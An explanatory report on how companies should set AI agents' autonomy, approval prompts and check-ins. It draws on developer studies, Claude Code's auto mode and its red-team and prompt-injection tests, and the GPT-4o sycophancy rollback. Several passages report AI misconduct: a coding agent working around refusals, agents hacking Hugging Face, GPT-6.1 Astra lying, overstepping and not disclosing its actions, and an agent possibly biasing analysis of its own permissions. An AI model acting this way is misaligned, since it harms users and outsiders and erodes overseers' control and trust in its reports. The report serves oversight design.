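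Some of the difference between developers may come from how they read the scale, since one person's 3 could mean the same as another's 4. The researchers had first tried Feng and colleagues' five user roles, but people in the pilot study found them hard to interpret. Still, the pattern is probably real, because Choudhuri and colleagues also found that personal leanings explained far more than the kind of task did.

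Developers may still consider risk, because the kind of activity is a poor guide to what an agent might do during it. Testing can involve a harmless calculation or a command that wipes a database, and Salerno and colleagues found that people react very differently to reading and deleting. A company would do better to set permissions by action, for example by letting an agent read project files freely but making it ask before deleting any.

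### Careful reviewers who don't read the requests

About half of the 203 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of this group often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

A plausible reason for this is that developers can return to code later, but when a permission prompt appears, they have to predict what a command will do while they are in the middle of something else. A command that sends a password to the wrong place may also leave no trace in the finished code.

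People were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about internet access and connected tools, which 36% often approved that way. Some of these approvals were surely sensible, because familiar, harmless requests don't need close review. However, developers who granted more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, and they didn't make up for it with more safeguards. Permission prompts may therefore protect these developers the least.

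Developers who knew about the dangers were less careful when approving agents' actions. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems that could cause physical harm also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action.

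The more likely explanation is that developers who give agents a lot of freedom see more go wrong, not that hearing about accidents makes people careless. Whatever the reason, a company shouldn't expect a warning about past incidents to fix its approval process.

Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes to their code reviewed several types of action more closely, including destructive commands, though they may just be more careful people. But in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people also refused more unsafe requests when the prompt included more information for judging them, so better previews are more promising than sterner warnings.

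### Do people regret errors or overstepping?

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw. The students had all used chatbots but had little experience with agents. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
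| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this "delegation regret," meaning that people regret what an agent did without their authorization even though it did the job well.

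The students had asked the agent to send the email, so it hadn't plainly exceeded its instructions. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still said it should have waited for a person to review it. So some users who ask an agent to write and send an email expect to review it before it goes out.

The study is good evidence that people can object to what an agent does without objecting to how well it does it. It is weaker evidence that they mind overstepping more than errors. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so worse writing may explain some of the lost trust. None of the tasks had the agent make a serious mistake while staying within its authority, so the study couldn't compare the two directly. Asking people what was risky also invites them to mention risks.

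Pochampally and colleagues also argue that the need to ask first depends on whether an action is irreversible and visible to others, not on how high the stakes are. They had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet students hardly wanted the agent to ask first. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student still had to submit it, so the contrast is between advice and action. If OpenClaw had submitted the assignment itself, the students might have been as unhappy as they were about the email.

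Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a new file without telling them, and one complained about the lack of notice. A short message afterward might have been enough, and it wouldn't have interrupted anyone.

### When a question is worth the interruption

If an agent asks, it interrupts the user and may sit idle until she answers. If it guesses, it may have to redo the work or may do harm that nobody can undo. Let g be the chance that its guess is wrong, W the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. It should ask if

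g × W > c

The earlier formula for approvals included d, the chance that the user catches a mistake. Asking users what they want has a major advantage over permission prompts, because they are likely to know the answer and the agent can usually leave d out.

Suppose the lamp seller tells her agent to clear the refund queue, which includes ten $50 claims from customers who dropped their own lamps. If there is a 20% chance that she doesn't want to pay those claims, paying them without asking costs her $100 on average (0.2 × $500). Answering a question would take her 30 seconds, or $0.50 of her time, so the agent should ask. Now suppose the agent is choosing between "Best" and "Kind regards" in a draft email, with the same 20% chance of choosing wrong. She can fix the sign-off in ten seconds, so guessing costs about three cents on average, and the agent should pick one without asking.

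The delay a question causes also depends on when the agent asks it. If she is asleep, a question could hold up the whole queue for eight hours. The agent can avoid most of that delay by processing the other claims while it waits.

However, the formula works only if the agent allows for the possibility that it is wrong. An agent that is certain she wants to refund dropped lamps will set g at zero and never ask. For actions where a mistake would do serious harm, a fixed rule that makes the agent stop however confident it is would be safer.

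About 65% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. They had interrupted agents mostly for misunderstanding the task or going in the wrong direction (65%), choosing a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changing more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

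So people want check-ins before critical changes even though risky commands aren't the main reason they interrupt. Both can be true if such commands are rare but very harmful when they go wrong. Interruptions show where agents often make mistakes, while the demand for check-ins also reflects where a mistake would do the most harm. A company that relied on interruptions alone would design plenty of questions about intent but might not have the agent ask before deleting a database.

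People also wanted check-ins for the problems they had personally run into.

| Problem that made people interrupt | Check-in they wanted | Wanted by people who reported the problem | Wanted by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
| Changed more than requested | When the agent departs from the plan | 59% | 34% |
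| Took too much time or money | When time or usage exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

Claude Code already stops more often to ask what its user wants than to get approval, which suits these preferences fairly well.

### Checking midway or at the end

In a long task, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error.

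In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as planning a trip. When the result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, looked through the steps for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but they didn't want to check everything either. One said "I'd rather do it myself" than check everything.

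The researchers then built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the user's total time. It weighs the time each check takes against the time the user would spend finding mistakes and redoing work.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a task has N steps and the user checks after every n of them. Each step takes s seconds and is right with probability q, and each check takes k seconds. If she always notices an error and the agent then repeats all the steps since the last check, the expected time is

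(N / n) × (n × s + k) / qⁿ

Here are the results for 20 steps of 10 seconds each, with 30 seconds per check.

| User checks | Each step is right 95% of the time | Each step is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 14.0 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| After every 5 steps | 6.9 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| After every 10 steps | 7.2 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Only at the end | 10.7 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

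The user saves almost four minutes by checking the less reliable agent every five steps instead of only at the end, but with the more reliable one she does best to wait until the end. The right number of check-ins therefore falls as agents improve, so a schedule set for an older model may waste time with a newer one.

Zhou and colleagues tested their own model with 48 people, who supervised agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end. Thirty-nine people (81%) preferred the checks along the way, and tasks with those checks took 13.54% less time on average.

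That is a strong preference, though the agents were simulations whose mistakes the researchers had chosen in advance. The study also didn't include other options, such as checking every step or letting the agent decide when it was unsure. The researchers designed their model partly because agents in 2025 were right only about 30% of the time on some multi-step tests. The saving might be smaller with today's much better agents.

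The model also includes only time, and it applies only when the agent can redo whatever went wrong. An agent can replace the wrong brand of flour in a shopping cart, but it can't unsend an email. Actions that can't be undone need a check just before they happen, even when checking at another point would save more time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

In their published guidelines for how their models should behave, Anthropic and OpenAI give similar advice about an agent's scope, though they express it differently.

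In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude, Anthropic's model, to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally." If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and it notices another, it should mention the second bug but not necessarily fix it. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But the faults they list include asking more questions than necessary during simple tasks, along with needless refusals and lectures.

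They are stricter about actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, which Claude shouldn't take even if a user asks. If Claude has concerns about a task, it should ideally raise them before starting, because a half-finished job can be worse than one that is finished or never begun. They compare this to a surgeon with concerns, who should decline to operate rather than stop partway through.

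This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' case for checking midway if the agent chooses its stopping points well. It can safely pause after filling a shopping cart, but it shouldn't pause between canceling someone's old flight and booking the new one. It should raise any doubts about the new flight before it cancels anything.

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. Under the new version, models should also respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable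 consequences of their actions.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more specific about when to ask. OpenAI (2025) wanted a model to work out which of its actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. That is close to asking when g × W is large. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so this is probably still roughly what OpenAI wants.

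Both companies therefore leave much of the decision to the model's judgment. That makes sense for unclear requests, because nobody could write a rule for every ambiguous sentence, but it makes the agent harder to predict. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge this trade-off and think firm rules make the most sense where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. By that reasoning, the lamp seller should let her agent decide which questions to ask, but put a firm $50 cap on what it pays out.

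She would also be wise to have the payment system enforce the cap. The two documents describe the companies' aims, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behavior might not always match them. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that a coding agent had kept working after being refused several requests, apparently by finding a way around the refusals.

### What settings and learned preferences can fix

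Suppose a company's coding agent runs tests without supervision by default. That would suit many of the 53% of developers who chose a high level of autonomy for testing, but it would go too far for many of the rest. If the agent asked before every test, the complaints would come from the 53% instead. An intermediate default would severely annoy fewer people, but it would still be too cautious for some and too permissive for others.

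The obvious solution is to let users choose how much autonomy an agent has. Settings work well for limits that a user knows in advance and can state simply, such as a spending cap or a folder the agent mustn't open. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about 56% of respondents wanted finer control over permissions. One respondent wanted to confine an agent to selected folders and tools so that they wouldn't have to watch it constantly.

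Separate settings for each type of action would also have helped the students who used OpenClaw. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that a user could let an agent search files freely but have it ask once before writing files and every time before sending an email. They warn that with too many options, people may just allow or forbid everything. Choosing "ask" also doesn't reliably prevent overreach, since the participants in Yan's experiment who chose it then approved most of the overreach they saw.

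A permission also can't express everything a user has in mind. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others as well, which its permissions allowed but the user hadn't wanted. A refusal can be just as unclear. A developer who won't let an agent open her password file may be happy for it to find another solution, or she may not want it to do anything that requires her password. The researchers suggest letting users say which they mean.

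An agent could instead learn what its user prefers. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that learns from a developer's decisions and feedback when a coding agent should ask for more input. This could reduce the work of choosing settings, and the system could learn the individual habits that explain much of the variation between developers. It could also learn that someone approves nearly everything on a personal project but wants to discuss each change at work.

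But careless approvals would give such a system misleading data, and nearly two-thirds of the 203 developers often approved some type of action without looking closely. The system would also have little data on rare disasters, because most users have never had to decide whether an agent may delete a customer database. New users have no history, so the company still has to choose a default for them.

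An agent could learn how often its user likes progress reports, how much detail she wants and which small choices she is happy to leave to it. If it gets one of these wrong, she can easily correct it. But permission to spend more money, delete files or write to strangers should come from a setting that she changes herself.

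## How should customer feedback be weighed when deciding whether to extend an agent's autonomy?

Customer feedback can show a company where its agent's limits annoy people and which permissions they want to grant. It is poor evidence that granting those permissions would be safe, because customers miss many of an agent's mistakes and may never hear about harm to anyone else. A company should mostly use feedback to decide what to test.

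Suppose the company that makes the lamp seller's refund agent has 10,000 customers, all small shops, and is deciding whether the agent should pay refunds without approval. It can consult eight kinds of feedback.

| Signal | Whose view it reflects | What it measures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Customers with a problem who think writing in will help | Which problems are annoying enough to report | It misses people who give up quietly |
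| Feature requests | Keen users who know the product well | Solutions that users have thought of | Something else might fix the problem better |
| Large customers' demands | Managers and buyers, often through a salesperson | What would win or keep a contract | The people asking may never use the agent |
| Ratings | People willing to click a score | How the result looked at the time | It misses mistakes that surface later |
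| Settings | Everyone, including people who never opened the menu | What the agent may currently do | Defaults look like choices |
| Interruptions | People who watch the agent work | Where the agent needed correcting | Someone who has stopped watching never interrupts |
| Cancellations | Customers unhappy enough to leave | Whether the whole product is worth its price | People also leave because of price or a rival product |
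| Randomized trials | The customers in the trial | What a change caused, for the outcomes the company recorded | Rare or slow harm may not show up |

A feature request may not describe what the customer actually needs. A shop owner who writes "let me turn off approvals" may just be tired of approving $8 refunds, and a rule for small refunds would satisfy her at much less risk. The company could find out by asking which of the agent's recent approval requests she thought were unnecessary.

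A large customer's decision is easy to mistake for the preferences of all its employees. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents three companies that use auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which an automated check replaces permission prompts. According to Anthropic, one of them, Garner Health, made it the default for all 550 employees, but that was a single decision by management and doesn't show what the employees wanted. Feedback from another, the payroll company Gusto, is more informative. It said that tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. But Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so a company that had tried auto mode and dropped it would be unlikely to appear.

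Randomized trials avoid most of these problems, but small ones miss many real effects. Suppose 3% of customers cancel in a normal month, and letting the agent pay by itself would raise that to 3.5%. The company would need about 20,000 customers in each half of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With only 10,000 customers in total, it could easily drive people away without detecting it.

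### Correcting for who writes in

Suppose the company gets 200 tickets about permissions, 160 asking for fewer prompts and 40 asking for more control. If 8% of the customers who want fewer prompts write in, compared with 2% of those who want more control, dividing the tickets by these rates gives 2,000 customers on each side, even though the tickets favor fewer prompts by four to one.

160 / 0.08 = 2,000 customers who want fewer prompts

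40 / 0.02 = 2,000 customers who want more control

The two groups are the same size, but it's quite plausible that they would write in at such different rates. An owner who dislikes the prompts is reminded of it all day, while one who distrusts the agent can stop using it for refunds and never mention it.

The company can estimate the rates by asking a random sample of customers what they want and then looking up which of them had sent tickets. Suppose it asks 1,000 customers and finds 200 who want fewer prompts, 16 of whom had sent tickets, and 200 who want more control, four of whom had. Four people are too few for a reliable estimate. The true rate in the second group could be anywhere from about 0.55% to 5%, so between 800 and 7,300 customers could want more control.

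However, the company no longer needs the tickets to estimate the size of each group, because the survey already shows that each makes up about 20% of customers, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The tickets are still useful for learning what went wrong and for whom. Without a survey, the calculation mainly shows that the four-to-one majority may not be real.

Even accurate counts aren't enough to make the decision. One group might gain a minute a day while the other risks losing money. Both might also be happy with the same change, such as a $50 cap with no prompts below it. The remaining 6,000 customers asked for neither, but a new default would apply to them too.

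### What satisfied customers don't notice

If n independent sessions pass without a harmful event, a company can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each session has probability p of harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 3,000 sessions without harm, for example, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000 sessions.

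After 3,000 sessions without harm, an agent's rate of harmful sessions could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the agent then handles 100,000 sessions a month, it could cause harm in up to 100 of them. The company would need about 300,000 sessions without harm to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that someone notices and reports every harmful event. If customers report only a quarter of them, 3,000 sessions without a report provide about as much evidence as 750 properly checked sessions with no harm found, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 250.

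Customers are least likely to report harm that falls on other people. Suppose the refund agent wrongly turns down buyers whose lamps arrived broken. The lamp seller might sincerely give the agent five stars, since each wrong refusal saves her $50. The buyers have no reason to contact a software company they have never heard of, so the problem would not show up in the company's customer feedback.

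An agent's maker can also fail to notice harm to outsiders. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until a week later. OpenAI responded partly by monitoring its agents more closely. The maker of the refund agent could similarly check a random sample of refunds itself and give buyers a way to complain to it directly.

### Users liked GPT-4o's sycophantic update

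OpenAI has released a bad update partly because users liked it. In April 2025 it changed GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback contributed to a model's sycophancy. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, so training made the model more likely to give answers like the ones people had rated highly, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

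User feedback then helped the update pass review. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded favorably, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

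Users probably did like the new version in the A/B test, but the test didn't measure whether it was good for them. A trial of an agent that asks fewer questions could go wrong in the same way, because customers might enjoy the first week and not discover the agent's mistakes until the third. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

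Yet feedback also helped OpenAI discover the problem. It watched early usage and feedback for two days after the launch, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Complaints seem more informative than praise here, much as a refused permission prompt is more informative than an approved one. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

In response to this episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its reviews and promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. The episode doesn't show that a company should always trust its experts' hunches over its data. If it dropped every update that someone found slightly off, it would lose many good ones.

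### Anthropic makes auto mode the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode a week later, unless users or their administrators had already chosen another default. Anthropic relied on users' approvals and settings to argue that people were tired of prompts and often didn't read them, and on separate tests to argue that removing the prompts was safe. That is a sensible way to divide the evidence, and it's roughly what OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o.

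The main test was the experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% that auto mode blocked alone. People might do better if they reviewed only a few of the riskiest commands and weren't worn down by routine ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

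Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the automated check. Apollo found weaknesses, and after Anthropic fixed them, the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to defeat the check, so these rates don't show how often it misses something in ordinary use.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. It tried 72 attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, repeating each attack ten times per model, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if the 720 attempts on each model were independent. But repeats of the same attack are likely to end the same way, and counting each attack once raises the limit to about 4%.

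A fixed set of attacks also can't cover whatever attackers try next. Thirteen days after the new default took effect, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

The evidence from real projects has a different weakness, because Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but the two modes could still be equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would match those Anthropic reported. The announcement doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule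 this out.

Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes put forward for review). This figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of usefulness, because these users may have been more productive to begin with, and more code isn't necessarily better.

At Gusto, the automated check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check was "doing real work," but false alarms alone could account for the figure. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the March version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in real use. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The check may have improved by the time Gusto used it, however.

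### Who had to opt in, and what critics said

Anthropic at first let Enterprise customers, and people who use Claude Code through its API or a cloud provider, choose whether to turn on auto mode. It said this would give administrators time to review the change. That makes sense, because an administrator may be responsible for what hundreds of engineers' agents can access. But many individual users are also responsible for something important, and they got only a week's notice.

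By November 23, auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan, according to Ganglani (2026) in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*. Users could return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, but Vonk (2026) points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to "everyone who never thought about it." Vonk had already chosen auto mode in June, so this complaint doesn't come from dislike of the feature.

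Independent critics objected less to removing prompts than to relying on an AI system to replace them. Willison (2026) noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Willison would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Resilient Cyber had taken a similar view of the March version of auto mode, which missed 17% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's tests. It also wanted hard limits, such as lists of tools an agent can't use, but it considered auto mode a significant improvement because the realistic alternative for many users was no safety checks at all. Anthropic had similarly said in March that users who were sick of prompts could either set up a sandbox, which took effort to maintain, or switch off every prompt, which was usually unsafe.

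*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* also supports the decision, but it mostly repeats Anthropic's figures, so it adds little independent confirmation. More usefully, it describes a separate study of over 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments. Reviewers may have become less careful, but better code could also explain the changes.

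Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover support tickets, cancellations or regret, and it includes no randomized trial on real projects. It compares auto mode only with the existing prompts, not with fewer, clearer ones. So there is fairly good evidence that auto mode is safer than prompts people ignore, but much less evidence that most users wanted it.

Anthropic could still learn a lot from what users do next. It could measure the share who go back to manual approval, especially after something goes wrong, and survey users a month later about whether the agent had done anything they wished it had asked about first.

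### When tests outweigh demand

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Observers had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), which should have appealed to people who want more autonomous agents. But in OpenAI's tests, it was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

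*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. These threats could help OpenAI estimate how much business it might lose, but not judge whether the model was safe.

A company should also test whether an agent gives up too easily, not only whether it oversteps. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model runs into difficulty. A refund agent that stopped whenever an order number looked odd would never overstep, but it would leave the lamp seller with most of the work. Customer complaints are a good way to discover this failure because customers readily notice it.

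### Extending authority in stages

The maker of the refund agent could proceed as follows.

1. Choose one narrow permission, such as paying refunds of up to $50 for broken items. Separate it from other tasks and from payments that the shop can't recover.
2. Ask a random sample of customers whether they want it, and what would worry them. If hardly anyone does, stop there.
3. Have the agent record what it would have paid while owners keep making the decisions. Staff should then examine a sample of the cases carefully, including some where the agent and the owner agreed, because both can be wrong.
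4. Offer the permission to a randomly chosen group of customers, with the cap enforced by the payment system. Compare wrong refunds, buyers' complaints and cancellations with those of customers who didn't get the offer.
5. Offer it to more customers in steps, and consider changing the default only at the end.
6. Decide before each step which results would end or reverse the expansion.

Demand determines what the company tests in the first two steps, but it can't make up for a bad result later. If 90% of customers want the agent to pay refunds by itself but it sends one in 20 to the wrong person, the company should improve the agent quickly.

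The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much testing each permission needs. The acceptable rates below are only examples.

| Permission | Acceptable rate of serious mistakes | Checked cases needed, with no serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $50 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| Refund up to $500 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Change the bank account that receives the shop's income | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

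A company can gather enough evidence in a few weeks to let an agent handle small refunds, but probably never enough to let it make decisions about the bank account. It should not let the agent make those decisions, however many customers ask for it. Claude Code has similar limits. According to Anthropic, none of its modes automatically approves certain commands that would delete critical folders, although users who have turned off all other checks can turn off that one too.

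One serious mistake needn't end a trial. If the agent makes one in 3,000 cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious mistakes rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000, which might still be acceptable for small refunds. But if a buyer tricked the agent into the mistake, other buyers could soon copy the trick, and the calculation would no longer apply.

Keeping the old version of the software is only part of being able to reverse an extension of autonomy. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and restoring an earlier version of a refund agent wouldn't recover money the newer version had already paid out. The company could hold each payment for a day so that owners can cancel it. It could also return individual shops to manual approval when something looks wrong, much as Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions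 in a row or 20 in one session.

OpenAI uses stages for whole models too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for release to the public. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. Testing on employees catches some problems before they reach customers, but it can't replace a trial with ordinary users, because a company's engineers aren't much like them.

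### How far should a company defer to its customers?

Customers know things that the software company doesn't. The lamp seller knows which suppliers are reliable, how her buyers react to a late refund and what an hour of her time is worth on a Friday evening. If a wrong refund costs only her, and she understands the odds, it is hard to see why the company should overrule her. She may also get around a limit she finds unreasonable, as Gusto's engineers did, and end up with less protection than if the company had offered a sensible option.

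Companies also have their own reasons to resist extending autonomy. A cautious default can protect the company from blame while using up customers' time. The refund agent's maker would hear about every bad payment, but it wouldn't have to compensate 10,000 owners for the hours they spent approving good ones.

The case against deferring to customers is strongest when someone else bears the risk. The lamp seller can accept the risk of losing her own $50, but she can't consent for a buyer to the risk that the agent will post his address online. She also can't estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a few hundred refunds, while the company can pool records from all its customers. Even if she'd be happy to take the risk, a default would impose it on other owners who had never considered it.

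Customers should have most of the say over small losses that they bear themselves and can recover. For harm that falls on others, or that customers can't notice, the company should set a limit that doesn't change with customer demand. Many permissions fall somewhere between, such as letting an agent email a shop's customers. For these, it is usually better to let customers turn the permission on, within a cap, than to make it the default.

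Jackson doubts that companies can be trusted with the most serious of these decisions either. The best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and a company that holds back a model may lose customers to a less careful rival. Jackson therefore wants governments to be able to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. This proposal is for the most capable models and would be excessive for a $50 refund. But the profit motive affects smaller decisions too, because a company that makes more money when customers use an agent more will easily believe that customers want the agent to do more.

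### When the agent analyzes the feedback

Companies increasingly use AI to sort tickets and summarize surveys, so they may ask an agent to analyze feedback about its own authority. A manager up for promotion wouldn't normally summarize her staff's opinions of her, and an agent's summary could also be biased, even if the agent doesn't want more authority. If its training rewarded finishing tasks without interruption, it might treat approval prompts as a problem to remove. Training that rewarded caution could bias it toward keeping them.

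The bias could be hard to spot because it could come from many small labeling choices that each look reasonable. Suppose a customer writes, "It keeps asking me about refunds I've already explained." The agent could label this as a request for more autonomy or as a complaint that it forgets instructions. If it chose the first label in 60 of 200 tickets, the summary would show strong demand for autonomy.

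Models do make mistakes when they describe their own work, though nobody seems to have measured how often. Kobie notes reports that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't tell people about actions it had or hadn't taken. Claude's labeling errors in Anthropic's February study were probably innocent, but they made other Claude agents look better supervised than they were.

A company can reduce the risk with fairly little work. Before the agent sees any tickets, staff should decide on the categories and on what result would justify a change. They should then label a random 50 of the 200 tickets themselves and compare their labels with the agent's. A model from a different developer could label the rest as a further check, though models trained in similar ways may share the same bias.

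Another test is to rewrite some tickets to ask for the opposite, for example by changing "stop asking me" to "ask me more often." If the agent recommends a change after 30 requests for fewer prompts but recommends further study after 30 equally clear requests for more, it isn't applying the same standard to both. The agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, and whoever approves a change should know that the agent wrote the analysis.
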